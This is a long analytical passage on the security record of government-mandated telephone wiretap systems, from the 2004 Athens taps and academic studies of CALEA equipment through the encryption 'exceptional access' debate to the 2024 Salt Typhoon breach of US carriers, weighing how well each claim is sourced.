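The claim that the Greek government consented is the least well-supported part of the story. It depends on unnamed sources, and *The Intercept* and *Kathimerini* published it together, so their articles do not independently confirm each other. When *Kathimerini* put the claim to a former high-ranking Greek official, he replied that it made sense and did not surprise him, but he did not say he knew of an agreement. The timing is also uncertain, because the published accounts do not say when the intruders added each number. *The Independent* describes the monitoring of the 106 targets as starting just before the Games. If the ministers were on the list from the first days, the taps did not begin as an agreed operation against terrorists that someone later redirected.

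If the official's story is true, Greece agreed to temporary access but could not independently confirm that the access had ended. Vodafone could not check either, because the software was hidden from its technicians and, on this account, the government had kept the arrangement secret. Ending the access depended on the NSA removing its own software. A former NSA official with long experience of foreign eavesdropping told The Intercept that the agency never removes such software.

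## Security tests, further breaches and the dispute over mandates, 2005–2023

The Athens taps showed that intruders could take over one carrier's interception software. Researchers later found weaknesses in other interception systems, and scandals at Telecom Italia and Google showed two other ways surveillance data could reach the wrong people. The findings were mixed. Some concerned suspects who disrupted their own taps, some concerned a design on paper, and one of the most quoted comes from a single conversation. Critics of CALEA nonetheless came to cite them together as proof that nobody can make mandated access safe.

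### Taps that the target could disrupt

Researchers at the University of Pennsylvania first studied the older method of tapping a landline. In this method, a police technician splices a small device called a loop extender into the suspect's line. The device copies the audio onto a second line that runs to the police, whose equipment records the call and decodes the numbers dialled. For *Signaling Vulnerabilities in Wiretapping Systems*, Sherr, Cronin and colleagues (2005) worked from published documents and from equipment bought in shops and on the surplus market.

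The researchers found that the police equipment responded to control signals sent on the same line as the conversation. A suspect who imitated the right signal could make the recorder stop while the call went on. Suspects could also garble the record of the numbers they dialled, or add calls that never took place. In a demonstration, the researchers recorded one laboratory call with two devices. The police recorder captured what sounded like a short, ordinary call, while a cheap consumer recorder from Radio Shack captured the whole conversation.

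Virtually all loop extenders had the weakness, and their design made it hard to fix. Some CALEA systems had it too, because they included a feature, requested by the Justice Department in 1999, that made them compatible with older equipment. Carriers and police could fix those systems by turning the feature off. By the rough estimates in the Justice Department inspector general's 2006 audit, few landline switches had working CALEA software, so loop extenders probably still mattered for landlines. But most police taps were on mobile phones.

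*Can They Hear Me Now?* (Sherr, Shah and colleagues, 2009) examined J-STD-025, the industry standard that most CALEA equipment followed. Police agencies and their suppliers do not disclose how they set up their taps, so the researchers did not test real ones. Instead, they used ordinary telephone and internet services and worked out what a tap on each would have had to report to the police. They assumed that the tap had the highest-capacity connection the standard recommended.

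The weak point was the signalling channel, which in the standard's preferred configuration carries 64 kilobits, or 8,000 bytes, a second. A message reporting that a phone is on or off the hook takes nearly 100 bytes, because it must also identify the case and the time, so the channel can carry about 80 such messages a second. That is more than enough for normal calls, but a suspect with a modern phone or internet connection can generate far more messages. In one experiment, a mobile data service generated reportable events at more than twice the rate the channel could carry, until the carrier's traffic controls took effect after four seconds.

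When the channel is full, the equipment drops messages and does not resend them. The messages carry no serial numbers, so the police may not notice that any are missing. The police can lose the conversation as well as the record of it, because the same messages start their recorder. Several taps can also share one channel, so a single suspect could disrupt the surveillance of others.

Blaze, one of the researchers, pointed out in his commentary *Weaknesses in CALEA Wiretaps* that more than 90 percent of legal taps in the US collected only call records, so an attack on the records mattered more than it might seem. He knew of no criminals who had used the technique, and a suspect who tried it could not tell whether it had worked.

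Neither study showed that an outsider could start a tap or listen to one. In their 2009 paper, Sherr and colleagues explicitly set that question aside. Their findings bear on it indirectly, by showing how the industry developed the standard. The standard had a 24-page annex on delivering the content of calls but less than two pages on the signalling channel, with no guidance on how much capacity the channel needed. Blaze concluded that the protocols had apparently gone into virtually every switch in the country without a meaningful security analysis. Anyone who had considered what a hostile user might do would probably have noticed that the channel could overflow.

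The 2005 study also recommended that police routinely compare their record of a tap with the telephone company's record of the same calls. This check can expose missing or invented calls on an authorised tap but, unlike a reconciliation audit, cannot find an unauthorised tap.

### Cisco's published design

In 2010 Cross, who managed a security research team at IBM, examined how an outsider might start a tap. *Exploiting Lawful Intercept to Wiretap the Internet* reviewed the interception design of Cisco, whose routers carry much of the internet's traffic. Cross chose Cisco because it was the only manufacturer that had published its design. The Internet Engineering Task Force had refused to write wiretapping into its standards, but it encouraged manufacturers to publish their own designs so that others could check them.

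In Cisco's design, the carrier's staff check the court order and enter the tap on a mediation device, a computer that serves as the administration function. The device instructs a router to copy the suspect's traffic and send the copy back for delivery to the police. Anyone else who could get the router to accept such an instruction could bypass the staff and the mediation device, much as the Athens intruders had bypassed the staff and administration function there.

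Cross found several reasons to think this was possible. The protocol for sending instructions made a valid user name and password easier to guess than they should have been. A programming error made public in 2008 let outsiders into unpatched equipment without the password. Most versions of Cisco's software that supported interception did not have the error, but a version for one line of large carrier routers did. The router would also send the copied traffic to any internet address given in the instruction, and Cisco recommended but did not require encryption for the system.

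The audit trail was also weak. Cisco's documentation implied that a router would raise an alert when someone tried to log in with the wrong password, but the versions Cross tested did not. When he reported this, Cisco replied that the router was behaving as expected and the documentation was wrong. Routers could also notify the mediation device about each running tap, which would have exposed any tap that the device had not requested. But the instruction that started a tap could turn those notifications off, so they would expose only intruders who left them on.

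Cross also identified a drawback specific to mandates. A network operator who learns of a flaw in an optional feature can switch the feature off if it isn't worth the risk, but a carrier legally required to provide interception may have to keep the interception system running while it waits for a repair.

Cross tested some of the router software, but did not break into a working carrier or find anyone who had. Dobbins wrote in a mailing-list post, *NSA able to compromise Cisco, Juniper, Huawei switches* (2013), that as far as he knew, Cisco's interception function did nothing until an operator explicitly enabled it. That would protect companies that own the equipment but have no use for interception, though not carriers legally required to enable it. According to the OpenNet Initiative's *How Legal Wiretaps Could Let Hackers In* (2010), Cross believed that other manufacturers' systems had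 similar weaknesses, but those companies had published nothing he could check. The flaws he found therefore do not show that Cisco's system was worse than its competitors'.

### The NSA's tests of telephone switches

The broadest claim about CALEA equipment is that the NSA tested it and found security problems in every switch. Schneier wrote in *The Problems with CALEA-II* in June 2013 that every phone switch the Defense Department had bought had flaws in its wiretapping system, and that this had become known in 2012.

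Landau writes that in 2011 she spoke to Richard "Dickie" George, who was technical director of the NSA's Information Assurance Directorate, which protects communications. He told her that several large manufacturers had submitted CALEA-compliant switches for testing, as required before the Defense Department could use them, and that the NSA had found problems in every switch it tested.

George was in a good position to know, and he had no obvious reason to exaggerate the faults in equipment that his own government required. But Landau cites no test report, and she does not give the number of switches, describe the problems or say whether the manufacturers fixed them before the Defense Department bought anything. She also does not place the problems in the interception software, as Schneier does. George did not comment on the switches that the NSA had not tested, though Landau reasonably infers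 that they were probably insecure too.

The claim also lacks a comparison. A skilled team that closely examines software as complicated as a telephone switch's will nearly always find flaws. To show that CALEA made the switches less secure, one would need to know how many flaws the NSA found in similar switches without interception. George's account is good evidence that manufacturers were selling CALEA switches with security flaws, but poor evidence of how many of those flaws the mandate caused.

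Landau also describes meeting with the FCC the same year. She asked whether its oversight of CALEA included threat modelling, which means working out systematically who might attack a system and how. For most of the meeting she could not make herself understood. Near the end, she writes, the FCC's engineers and lawyers said, "Oh my God, we never thought about this." This too is one participant's recollection, but it fits the public record, in which the FCC's rules governed the conduct of carriers' employees and did not require anyone to test the equipment. The Defense Department had its switches tested before buying them, but there was no equivalent requirement for the public network.

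### Insiders at Telecom Italia

In September 2006, magistrates in Milan ordered the arrest of Giuliano Tavaroli and several others. Tavaroli had been head of security at Telecom Italia, the country's largest telephone company. Prosecutors accused the group of compiling secret files on thousands of people, partly from telephone records obtained inside the company. Tavaroli later accepted a plea bargain.

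Schneier's 2013 essay attributes scandals in both Greece and Italy to the sale of CALEA-style switches abroad. The link is plausible for Greece, where the intruders used the interception software, but much weaker for Italy. The Italian criminal case centred on the files and the telephone records, although some accounts in English describe illegal wiretaps on thousands of Italians. An employee who can search billing records can find out whom a person calls, and when, without using the intercept function. Every telephone company keeps such records, whether or not the law requires it to build in wiretapping.

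The case is more relevant as a warning about safeguards that depend on employees. CALEA's security clause relies on a carrier's own staff to stop unauthorised taps, but the man under arrest in Milan had run the department that would normally investigate misuse. A reconciliation audit would not have exposed the searches either, because looking up old records does not start a tap. Telecom Italia would have needed a log of every search, stored where its security staff could not alter it and reviewed by someone who did not report to them.

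### The surveillance database at Google

In January 2010, Google announced that intruders operating from China had broken into its systems. They had stolen intellectual property and targeted the email accounts of human-rights activists. Google asked the NSA for help. *Under the Radar* (Landau, 2014) calls this a sensible choice because no other government agency had the expertise. Google's announcement did not mention surveillance orders.

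The *Washington Post*, citing current and former government officials, reported in May 2013 that the intruders had also reached a sensitive database containing years of information about US surveillance targets. No technical report on this part of the breach has become public, and access to the database does not establish how much of it the intruders read or copied. Within weeks, Schneier made the broader claim that they had breached Google's system for providing surveillance data to the FBI, which suggests that they could have received the targets' email as well as their names. The passage from the *Post* that Landau quotes describes only the information about targets.

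Even that would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. If the service has ten agents in the United States who use Gmail, and three of them appear in the database, it knows that the FBI is watching those three. It can bring them home, or leave them in place and use them to feed the FBI false information. If the database includes the date of each order, the service can also look for the mistake that gave each agent away.

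The service also learns something about the other seven, though less reliably, because the FBI may be watching them through another company or following them without electronic surveillance. Landau adds that such a list also names other countries' agents, so a service that steals it could learn which Russian or Iranian agents the Americans have found. The FBI may not know that anyone has read the list, since reading it doesn't interrupt the taps, and investigators may go on listening to someone who knows about the tap.

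CALEA did not create the database breached at Google, although critics often mention the two together. The law did not cover email, and Google had staff who answered court orders for individual accounts. Any company that receives secret orders has to keep some record of them, so repealing an interception mandate would not eliminate the target list. A company can make the list less valuable by deleting old entries and storing the rest away from its ordinary network. The database held several years of targets, which suggests that Google had not done enough of either.

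### Whether to build access in

While these cases accumulated, the FBI was trying to extend the mandate. The House Judiciary Committee's *Going Dark* (2011) records testimony by Valerie Caproni, the FBI's general counsel, that people were moving from telephones to email, chat and social networks. Investigators were increasingly serving wiretap orders on companies that CALEA did not cover and that had never built a way to carry them out. The FBI called this problem "going dark".

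The dispute was over how many such cases there were and what harm a remedy would do, since nobody seriously denied that they existed. Representative Bobby Scott said that some companies named in press reports had told him they had received no specific complaints from the police. The FBI had presented its evidence to him in a classified briefing, and he objected to changing the law on the basis of secret arguments. John Conyers, the committee's senior Democrat, said that forcing companies to build back doors would make the country less safe.

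The government was also divided. According to Landau's 2014 article, the NSA had accepted public use of strong encryption by the end of the 1990s, partly because the Defense Department needed secure commercial products. When the FBI suggested controls on encryption in 2010, the Defense Department did not support them.

After 2014, encryption became the main subject of the dispute. Apple had changed its iPhones so that it could no longer unlock them for the police, and WhatsApp and other messaging services were adopting end-to-end encryption, in which only the users' devices hold the keys. Officials wanted companies to keep a way to produce readable data under a warrant, which engineers called exceptional access.

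Fifteen computer scientists and security specialists responded in July 2015. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, in *Keys Under Doormats*, made three technical arguments:

- Modern messaging systems create temporary keys and delete them after use, so that a thief who breaks in today cannot read last year's messages. A provider that must be able to decrypt old messages has to keep the keys, or some other means of recovering them, and loses that protection.
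- Exceptional access makes systems more complex. It has to work with every other feature of a product, for many agencies in many countries, and secrecy about how the police use it makes it hard to test. Each addition is another place for a mistake.
- Whoever holds the keys becomes a concentrated target. An intruder would otherwise have to attack users one at a time, but with the keys he could read the messages of a great many people.

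The evidence at the time supported the second argument quite well. Athens, the Pennsylvania studies and Cross's review all concerned interception features whose designers had overlooked ways to abuse them. The Google report supported the third to some extent, because it described intruders reaching the records of many surveillance targets held in one place. But none of these cases involved a store of decryption keys, so they could show only that such a store would attract attack, not how likely a well-defended one was to fail.

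Officials replied that the companies had not tried hard enough. James Comey, then the FBI's director, told the Senate that month that he was not convinced a solution was impossible. In a 2017 speech at the US Naval Academy, Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein argued that responsible forms of access already existed, since companies managed security keys centrally, recovered data for people who forgot their passwords and sent software updates to millions of devices. On this reasoning, if Apple could guard the key that authenticates its updates, whose theft would be a disaster, it could also guard a key for warrants.

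This argument is stronger than many critics allowed, since it shows that a company can protect a very valuable key for years. But a key for warrants would be used differently from Apple's signing key. Apple signs updates on its own schedule, and a fraudulent update sent to many customers would probably be noticed. A warrant key would be in constant use at the request of thousands of police agencies, and every use would be secret. Someone with a stolen police account or a forged order might get data without stealing the key.

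Officials had more trouble showing how much the lack of access hindered investigations. The FBI said repeatedly that it had been unable to open nearly 7,800 devices in the 2017 fiscal year. In May 2018 the *Washington Post* reported that the bureau had counted many phones more than once, and that the true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. Even the lower figure could include phones linked to serious crimes, but it does not measure how many of those investigations failed or how many succeeded through other evidence. The FBI's counts of impeded wiretaps in 1994 had the same limitation.

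### The GCHQ proposal

In November 2018, Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two senior officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, offered a more specific idea in *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*. They accepted that governments should not have unrestricted access and that the service provider should take part in each interception. They noted that a messaging company usually controls the system that tells each phone who is in a conversation, so with a warrant it could add the police to a chat without telling the users. The messages would remain encrypted from end to end, but the police could read them too.

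The proposal avoided two of the problems described in *Keys Under Doormats*. It needed no master key, and it gave the police only messages sent after they joined, so the company could still delete its temporary keys. Levy and Robinson compared it to the crocodile clips once used to tap telephones.

Opponents called it the ghost proposal. In May 2019, 47 signatories, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, WhatsApp, civil-liberties groups and individual experts, published an open letter against it. They argued that the company would have to send a false key to the people in the conversation and alter the software to hide the new participant from them. Users rely on the software to show them who can read their messages. If a company can falsify that information for the police, an intruder or a dishonest employee might be able to do the same. Levy responded that the proposal was hypothetical and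 that he and Robinson had meant it as a starting point for discussion.

The risk depends largely on who would receive the altered software. If every copy of the app could hide a participant, anyone who gained control of the company's identity system could get into any user's conversations. If the company sent a special version only to the suspect, the exposure would be much smaller, but people would have reason to distrust the software updates they need for their security. The officials' short essay did not settle this question, and nobody built a public version for outsiders to test.

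### How far the evidence went

Schneier made the critics' strongest claim in a 2013 essay, arguing that no system can give the FBI secret access without giving similar access to others. One NSA operation suggests that this claim goes too far. The operation involved Dual EC, a method of generating random numbers for encryption that the US standards agency approved in 2006. Dual EC used two fixed values, and anyone who knew the mathematical relationship between them could predict its output and read the encrypted traffic. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 pointed to the NSA as the source of the weakness. Landau noted in a 2014 article that only the NSA had the key to this back door. Others could see that the back door might exist, but they could not use it.

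In December 2015, however, the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed that someone had inserted unauthorised code into its firewall software. Researchers found that the intruder had replaced one of the values Juniper used for Dual EC. The change, made in 2012, allowed whoever had chosen the new value to decrypt customers' traffic without stealing an existing key. Dual EC was a covert operation and not a lawful interception system, so the case provides little evidence about safeguards such as warrants. It does show that a back door that only the holder of a secret key can use may still give an intruder most of what he needs to build his own.

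As of 2023, no intrusion into a US carrier's wiretap system had become public, a point that defenders of CALEA could also cite. But this was weak evidence of security, because the FCC did not require tests and Cross had shown that an intruder in one major manufacturer's system might leave no trace. Landau writes that by 2016 the intelligence community knew of intrusions similar to the one in Athens, though she does not say where they took place. The public record could support the claim that carriers were running interception systems that nobody had adequately tested, but not an estimate of how often intruders had got in.

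### Using existing flaws instead

Bellovin, Blaze and colleagues (2014), who were among the critics, proposed in *Lawful Hacking* that the police instead use the flaws that already exist in almost every operating system and application. With a warrant, investigators would find out what device and software a suspect uses, choose a flaw that works against them and use it to install a wiretap on the device. The wiretap could collect messages before the software encrypts them. The FBI was already doing this on a small scale, with little public scrutiny.

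"Lawful Hacking" (2014) argued that software flaws will exist whether or not the police use them for wiretaps, while an interception mandate adds new ones to everybody's equipment. To limit the harm, it proposed requiring police to report each flaw to the software's maker as soon as they discover it. According to the paper, police would still have enough working flaws at any moment, because makers take time to write repairs and customers take time to install them.

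They raised most of the objections themselves. Police who depend on flaws may want them left unrepaired. When police buy flaws, they put money into a market where criminals also buy and sell. Local forces may lack the skill to use the tools, and some attempts will fail. The most serious concern was that someone might capture a tool and use it against the public.

In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published software taken from the NSA, a US intelligence agency, including a way into Microsoft Windows. Microsoft had released a patch a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, criminals used the flaw to spread the WannaCry ransomware around the world, disrupting hospitals across England. The NSA had kept the flaw for its own use. *Lawful Hacking* proposed a rule that would have forbidden the police to do the same. The rule would not have removed the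 danger entirely, because the paper's plan relied on the same delay in installing patches that made WannaCry so destructive.

The FBI's 2016 case against Apple shows the appeal and limits of hacking individual devices. The FBI asked a court to make Apple write software to help unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Before the court ruled, an outside company supplied a way in, and the FBI dropped the case. It got into the phone without creating a new way into anyone else's. But it had to pay a contractor to open a single device, which few local police forces could afford to do often. A mandate spreads that cost over every carrier and customer and makes each additional tap cheap. For the FBI this was a reason to prefer a mandate, while privacy advocates could see the expense of hacking as a useful limit on how many people the police would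 tap.

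## Salt Typhoon and the US carriers' wiretap systems, 2024

In 2024, US investigators found that intruders had broken into the country's largest telephone and internet carriers and reached the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps. The US government says the group, which Microsoft named Salt Typhoon, works for Chinese intelligence. China denies this. Critics of CALEA saw the breach as the failure they had long predicted.

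There is less public evidence than in the Athens case, where engineers recovered the intruders' software and the list of phones it tapped. As late as January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Salt Typhoon Hacks of Telecommunications Companies and Federal Response Implications* (2025), nobody had publicly disclosed the intruders' methods or the specific systems they had targeted. The official record consists mainly of short statements, briefings where some officials spoke anonymously, and a technical advisory from August 2025. Most of the detail about the wiretap systems comes from newspapers quoting unnamed officials. The government has confirmed that the intruders copied information related to court-ordered surveillance, but it has published no evidence that they started taps of their own.

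### How the breach became public

A senior official said in December 2024 that the FBI had begun investigating in late spring and early summer, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom espionage began with ‘much broader’ aims, officials say*. The carriers had apparently not noticed the intrusion. A *New York Times* article, republished as West Hawaii Today's *Emerging details of Chinese hack leave US officials increasingly concerned*, reports that Microsoft's researchers found it when they saw unusual data on sites that Salt Typhoon used and traced the data to the networks of Verizon, AT&T and other companies. Microsoft told the companies and the government, and officials said that without this tip the carriers might still not have known.

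On 5 October, the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the intruders had "potentially" accessed information from systems used for court-authorised wiretapping and might have had access to the equipment for months or longer, as relayed in Report's *WSJ* (2024). Reuters's summary of the story, carried in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *WSJ* (2024), instead states as fact that the intruders obtained information from those systems, and names Verizon, AT&T and Lumen among the victims.

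Official confirmation took longer. On 25 October, according to a letter from Senator Grassley, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) announced that they were investigating unauthorised access to commercial telecoms infrastructure by people affiliated with China. On 13 November, FBI and CISA (2024) issued a joint statement listing three kinds of loss:

- customers' call records
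- the private communications of a "limited number" of people, mostly in government or politics
- copies of "certain information that was subject to U.S. law enforcement requests" under court orders

The agencies did not name the system that held the court-ordered information. On 3 December, a senior FBI official told reporters that the intruders had accessed the carriers' CALEA systems, but these were only one of several targets. The FBI listed the same three losses in April 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *FBI asks public for tips about Salt Typhoon telecom hacks*.

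American investigators told the *New York Times* that the intruders withdrew after the *Journal* first wrote about them, which made it harder to determine what they had done.

### How the intruders got in

A carrier's routers direct traffic between its network, its customers and other carriers. Staff configure them remotely, ideally over a separate management network that outsiders cannot reach. The intruders took over routers whose owners had not patched old flaws, used valid accounts to reach more equipment, and met few internal barriers.

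The fullest description is in *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI that agencies from thirteen countries signed. It combines findings from many investigations, and the agencies cautioned that the activity it describes only "partially overlaps" with what security companies call Salt Typhoon. The advisory is therefore good evidence of how these intruders usually work, but it does not reconstruct the breach at any one US carrier.

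The agencies wrote that the intruders had considerable success with publicly known flaws. Investigators had not seen them use a zero-day, a flaw with no patch yet. One of the known flaws, in a Cisco feature called Smart Install, dated from 2018. Another, from 2023, let an outsider bypass a Cisco router's login page and create an administrator account. Many carriers had never installed the patches for these older flaws, according to Defense One's *Salt Typhoon hackers targeted over 80 countries, FBI says* (2025).

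Weak passwords also helped the intruders, since some devices accepted "cisco" as both user name and password. Once the intruders controlled a router, they could use its built-in diagnostic functions to record administrators logging in to other equipment. In at least one case, the router's settings file held the key that protected those logins, stored in an easily reversible form. With that key, the intruders could decrypt the recording and read the passwords.

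CALEA's rule that an employee must start each wiretap offers little protection against an intruder with a valid password, because the intruder appears on the network as an employee.

The carriers' networks did little to contain intruders. Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser, said in December 2024 that at one carrier the intruders had taken over a single administrator account with access to more than 100,000 routers, Cybersecurity Dive reported. According to The Record, she wanted carriers to divide their networks so that an intruder in one part could not easily reach the rest. Officials also told the *New York Times* that parts of the carriers' systems lacked multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

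Poor logging made all of this hard to see. Many of the breached systems were not properly equipped to log activity, according to Nextgov/FCW. In one case, the intruders erased logs, and the remaining logs were inadequate for determining the extent of the breach, CyberScoop reported. According to the advisory, the intruders also switched logging off or sent their traffic through tunnels that made it appear to come from inside the network, and on some Cisco routers they ran their tools in a separate compartment whose activity the router's ordinary log does not record by default.

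Officials disagreed about how much skill this took. Senator Mark Warner, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, called the sophistication "stunning". A senior CISA official said none of the methods appeared new or highly sophisticated, according to Axios' *Telcos struggle to boot Chinese hackers from networks*. The known methods fit the CISA official's description better, although using them across so many networks without detection must have taken patience. *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026) reported that the government had received a warning about the networks' weaknesses in 2022.

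### What they took

Most of the stolen data was call records. According to The Hill, the FBI official at the 3 December briefing said the intruders had taken a "large amount" of records showing where, when and with whom people communicated, but no voice or text content. Most of the people affected were thought to be in the Washington area. In February 2025, Cynthia Kaiser of the FBI's cyber division called the collection "gigantic and seemingly indiscriminate" (CyberScoop, 2025).

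Stolen call records can do harm even without the content of the calls. The *New York Times* reported that the FBI had told its field offices to check whether the theft had exposed informants, because an agent who repeatedly calls an informant from a bureau phone leaves a visible pattern in the records. Carriers keep call records for their own business, so the intruders did not need a wiretap system to steal them.

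The intruders also obtained the calls and texts of a much smaller group, whom official statements describe only as mostly involved in government or politics. Press reports name Donald Trump, JD Vance and members of Kamala Harris's campaign staff among the targets. Warner said the intruders could hear specific people for specific periods but had not listened around the clock, according to another *New York Times* article, republished in The Spokesman-Review as *China’s hacking reached deep into U.S. telecoms*. Investigators believed the intruders could not listen to past calls. Neuberger later said they had recorded calls of "very senior" political figures, according to ITPro's *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system*.

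These were ordinary phone calls and unencrypted texts. Officials said the intruders had not penetrated encrypted services such as WhatsApp and Signal, or messages sent between iPhones. End-to-end encryption protected the content whichever part of a carrier's network the intruders controlled. It could not hide the phone numbers in the carriers' records of ordinary calls or of police wiretap targets.

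On the court-ordered surveillance, the FBI and CISA confirmed only that the intruders had copied "certain information". But the *New York Times*, citing unnamed officials, reported in November 2024 that they had obtained a nearly complete list of the phone numbers that the Justice Department was monitoring through the carriers. The intruders could probably work out who was under surveillance by combining the numbers with location data. Officials said this almost certainly helped China discover which of its spies the United States had identified and which it had missed.

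The *Times* article is based on conversations with more than a dozen government and industry officials, so it is better sourced than most reports about the wiretap systems. But the government has not confirmed the claim about the list, and "nearly complete" is hard to interpret without knowing which carriers and which agencies' taps the list included. At the December briefing, the FBI official said that CALEA systems also handle orders to monitor foreign powers and their agents inside the United States, but would not say which foreign-intelligence systems the intruders had reached. If the intruders copied those orders, they obtained the part of the target list that would be most useful to China.

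### The number of victims

In November 2024, *Politico* reported that the hack had probably affected up to 80 telephone and internet companies. The White House's count, which covered only US carriers with confirmed breaches, was at least eight when first released on 4 December, according to Axios' *At least 8 U.S. telcos compromised in Chinese hack, White House says* (2024). Tucker reported a ninth on 27 December. The ninth company, which was not named, had discovered the breach by following the government's guidance on how to look for one, so other carriers might have missed intrusions because they had not looked in the same way.

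The number of people whose calls or messages the intruders obtained is also uncertain. The Intercept's *How to Protect Yourself From the Salt Typhoon Hack* (2024) cites a *Washington Post* figure of about 150. Neuberger later said that fewer than 100 people were directly affected. Digital Watch's summary of FBI figures from 2025, *FBI says China's Salt Typhoon breached millions of Americans' data*, mentions more than 100 current and former officials among the targets. These figures may not conflict, since the intruders did not necessarily obtain anything from every target.

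In February 2026, Michael Machtinger, an FBI deputy assistant director, gave the latest official figure for US victims, saying that the group had stolen information from "well over a million Americans directly", according to Nextgov/FCW's *Chinese telecom hackers likely holding stolen data ‘in perpetuity’ for later attempts*. This figure evidently includes people who had only records stolen, because it is thousands of times larger than any estimate of those whose calls or texts the intruders obtained.

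| Date | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Up to 80 telephone and internet companies | Press: *Politico*, relayed by Axios |
| November 2024 | About 150 people whose communications the intruders obtained | Press: *Washington Post*, relayed by The Intercept |
| 4 December 2024 | At least 8 US carriers, and carriers in dozens of countries | Official: White House, reported by Axios |
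| 27 December 2024 | 9 US carriers | Official: White House, reported by Tucker |
| December 2024 | Fewer than 100 people directly affected | Official: White House, reported by CyberScoop |
| August 2025 | Some 80 countries, and at least 600 organisations notified | Official: FBI, reported by Defense One |
| 2025 | About 200 US organisations compromised | Official figure, second-hand: Digital Watch |
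| February 2026 | Well over a million Americans' information stolen | Official: FBI, reported by Nextgov/FCW |

The FBI told 600 organisations that the group had shown interest in their systems, so that figure is not a count of confirmed breaches. None of the figures counts the wiretap systems that the intruders reached or the court orders they copied. Defense One reports only that the intruders breached the wiretap systems of "several" carriers.

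Accounts also differ on when the campaign began. In December 2024, officials said the operation had lasted up to two years. The 2025 advisory dates the wider activity to at least 2021, while the FBI's Brett Leatherman said the intrusions began in 2019 or earlier. These dates are for the whole campaign and do not establish how long the intruders had access to wiretap systems.

### Was the wiretap system the way in?

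The FBI and other investigators at first believed that the intruders had used stolen passwords and concentrated on the system for court-ordered taps, according to the *New York Times*. By late November, investigators had found that the group had moved much further through US networks by exploiting ageing equipment and weak connections between different systems.

Schneier (2024), in *China Possibly Hacking US “Lawful Access” Backdoor*, called the breach another example of the wrong eavesdroppers targeting an access mechanism built for the government. Writing three days after the *Journal*'s report, he inferred from its opening line that the intruders had attacked one of the intermediary companies that handle CALEA requests, and not the carriers directly. But the FBI and CISA later said that the intruders had compromised the carriers' own networks.

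The senior FBI official said on 3 December that the intruders had not necessarily entered every victim's network through the CALEA systems. At two of the victims, forensic analysis indicated that the intruders had been exploring other parts of the network before they moved to the CALEA system and the equipment around it.

This is the most specific official evidence available, but it covers only two victims. The next day, the White House said at least eight US carriers had been breached, so most of them have no comparable public account. The official's wording does not rule out that the intruders entered some carriers through the wiretap system. The official was also unnamed and worked for the FBI, which campaigned for CALEA and depends on it. The FBI had an obvious interest in playing down the law's part in the breach, although that does not make its forensic findings wrong.

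The 2025 advisory gives the official's account some support. It describes entry through weak credentials, trusted connections from other networks, and flaws in routers, firewalls and remote-access equipment, and its technical account does not mention interception systems. But a year after the investigation began, the agencies still called the intruders' initial entry routes a "critical information gap", so they did not claim to know how every intrusion had started.

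The other victims also suggest that the intruders did not need a wiretap system to get in. The advisory lists government, transport, lodging and military networks among the targets, and the group compromised a state's National Guard. CALEA did not require such organisations to build wiretapping into their networks.

The claim that the mandate caused the breach is therefore poorly supported. Landau, quoted by The Intercept, called the intrusion "the inevitable consequence of CALEA". If she meant the intrusion into the carriers' networks, the public evidence points instead to unpatched routers, weak passwords and missing barriers. If she meant the intrusion into the wiretap systems, her claim is stronger, because CALEA required those systems to exist. Even so, the intruders reached them through a network that the carriers had protected badly, and better protection might have kept the group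 out of the same systems.

Sean Vitka of the advocacy group Demand Progress argued instead that if the FBI could not keep its wiretap system safe, it could not protect a key to everyone's phones. But the systems belonged to the carriers, so the case is better evidence of what happens when the government requires many companies to build something sensitive than of how well the FBI would guard a single key.

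### Did the mandate make the damage worse?

There is better evidence that the mandate made the breach more damaging. Call records and politicians' calls would have been valuable to a foreign intelligence service in any case, but the wiretap systems also gave the intruders information about the government's own surveillance. The FBI and CISA confirmed that the intruders copied some of it.

The mandate accounts for only part of this harm, because carriers would have to keep some record of wiretap orders even without it. But CALEA requires every carrier it covers to maintain working wiretap equipment, which must store the targeted numbers and connect to the network that carries the calls. At two carriers, the intruders started elsewhere in that network and moved to the CALEA system. This would have been harder if the carriers had kept the orders on paper or on computers not connected to the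 network.

How much worse the mandate made the breach depends on whether the unconfirmed report about the list is true. If the intruders copied nearly all the numbers that the Justice Department was monitoring, this may have been the most serious loss of the three. If they copied only a few orders at one or two carriers, the bulk call records might have been more useful to them. The November statement is consistent with either possibility.

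### Did the intruders start taps of their own?

In Athens, the intruders used the carrier's own interception software to start taps. With access to the administration function, the Salt Typhoon intruders could similarly have added a politician's number and had the carrier's equipment send them copies of the calls.

The only direct suggestion that they did so comes from a Bloomberg article that Insurance Journal (2024) carried in November. An unnamed person familiar with the matter said it was "possible" that the group was getting audio by choosing numbers to monitor through the wiretap system and bypassing its safeguards. This is weak evidence, especially since investigators said at the time that they did not yet have the full picture.

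The *New York Times* reported soon afterwards that officials did not believe the Chinese had listened to the calls of people on the Justice Department's list. That list covers only existing taps, and nobody has suggested that Trump or Vance was on it. The intruders must therefore have heard the politicians' calls either by starting new taps in the wiretap system or by using different equipment.

The advisory describes one such alternative. Many routers have a mirroring function, which network engineers use to copy passing traffic to another device when they look for faults. The intruders turned this function on and collected traffic from particular customers' networks. This did not require an interception system, so removing CALEA's equipment would not have stopped them from eavesdropping.

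Mirroring would probably have been a harder way to listen to a chosen mobile phone than using a wiretap system. The intruder has to find a router that carries the right traffic, then pick out one person's call from everyone else's. A wiretap system does both automatically, given a phone number. Warner's description of listening to specific people for specific periods therefore fits a wiretap system, but an intruder could do the same by switching mirroring on and off. The agencies did not say in the advisory that the group had used mirroring to hear the politicians' calls.

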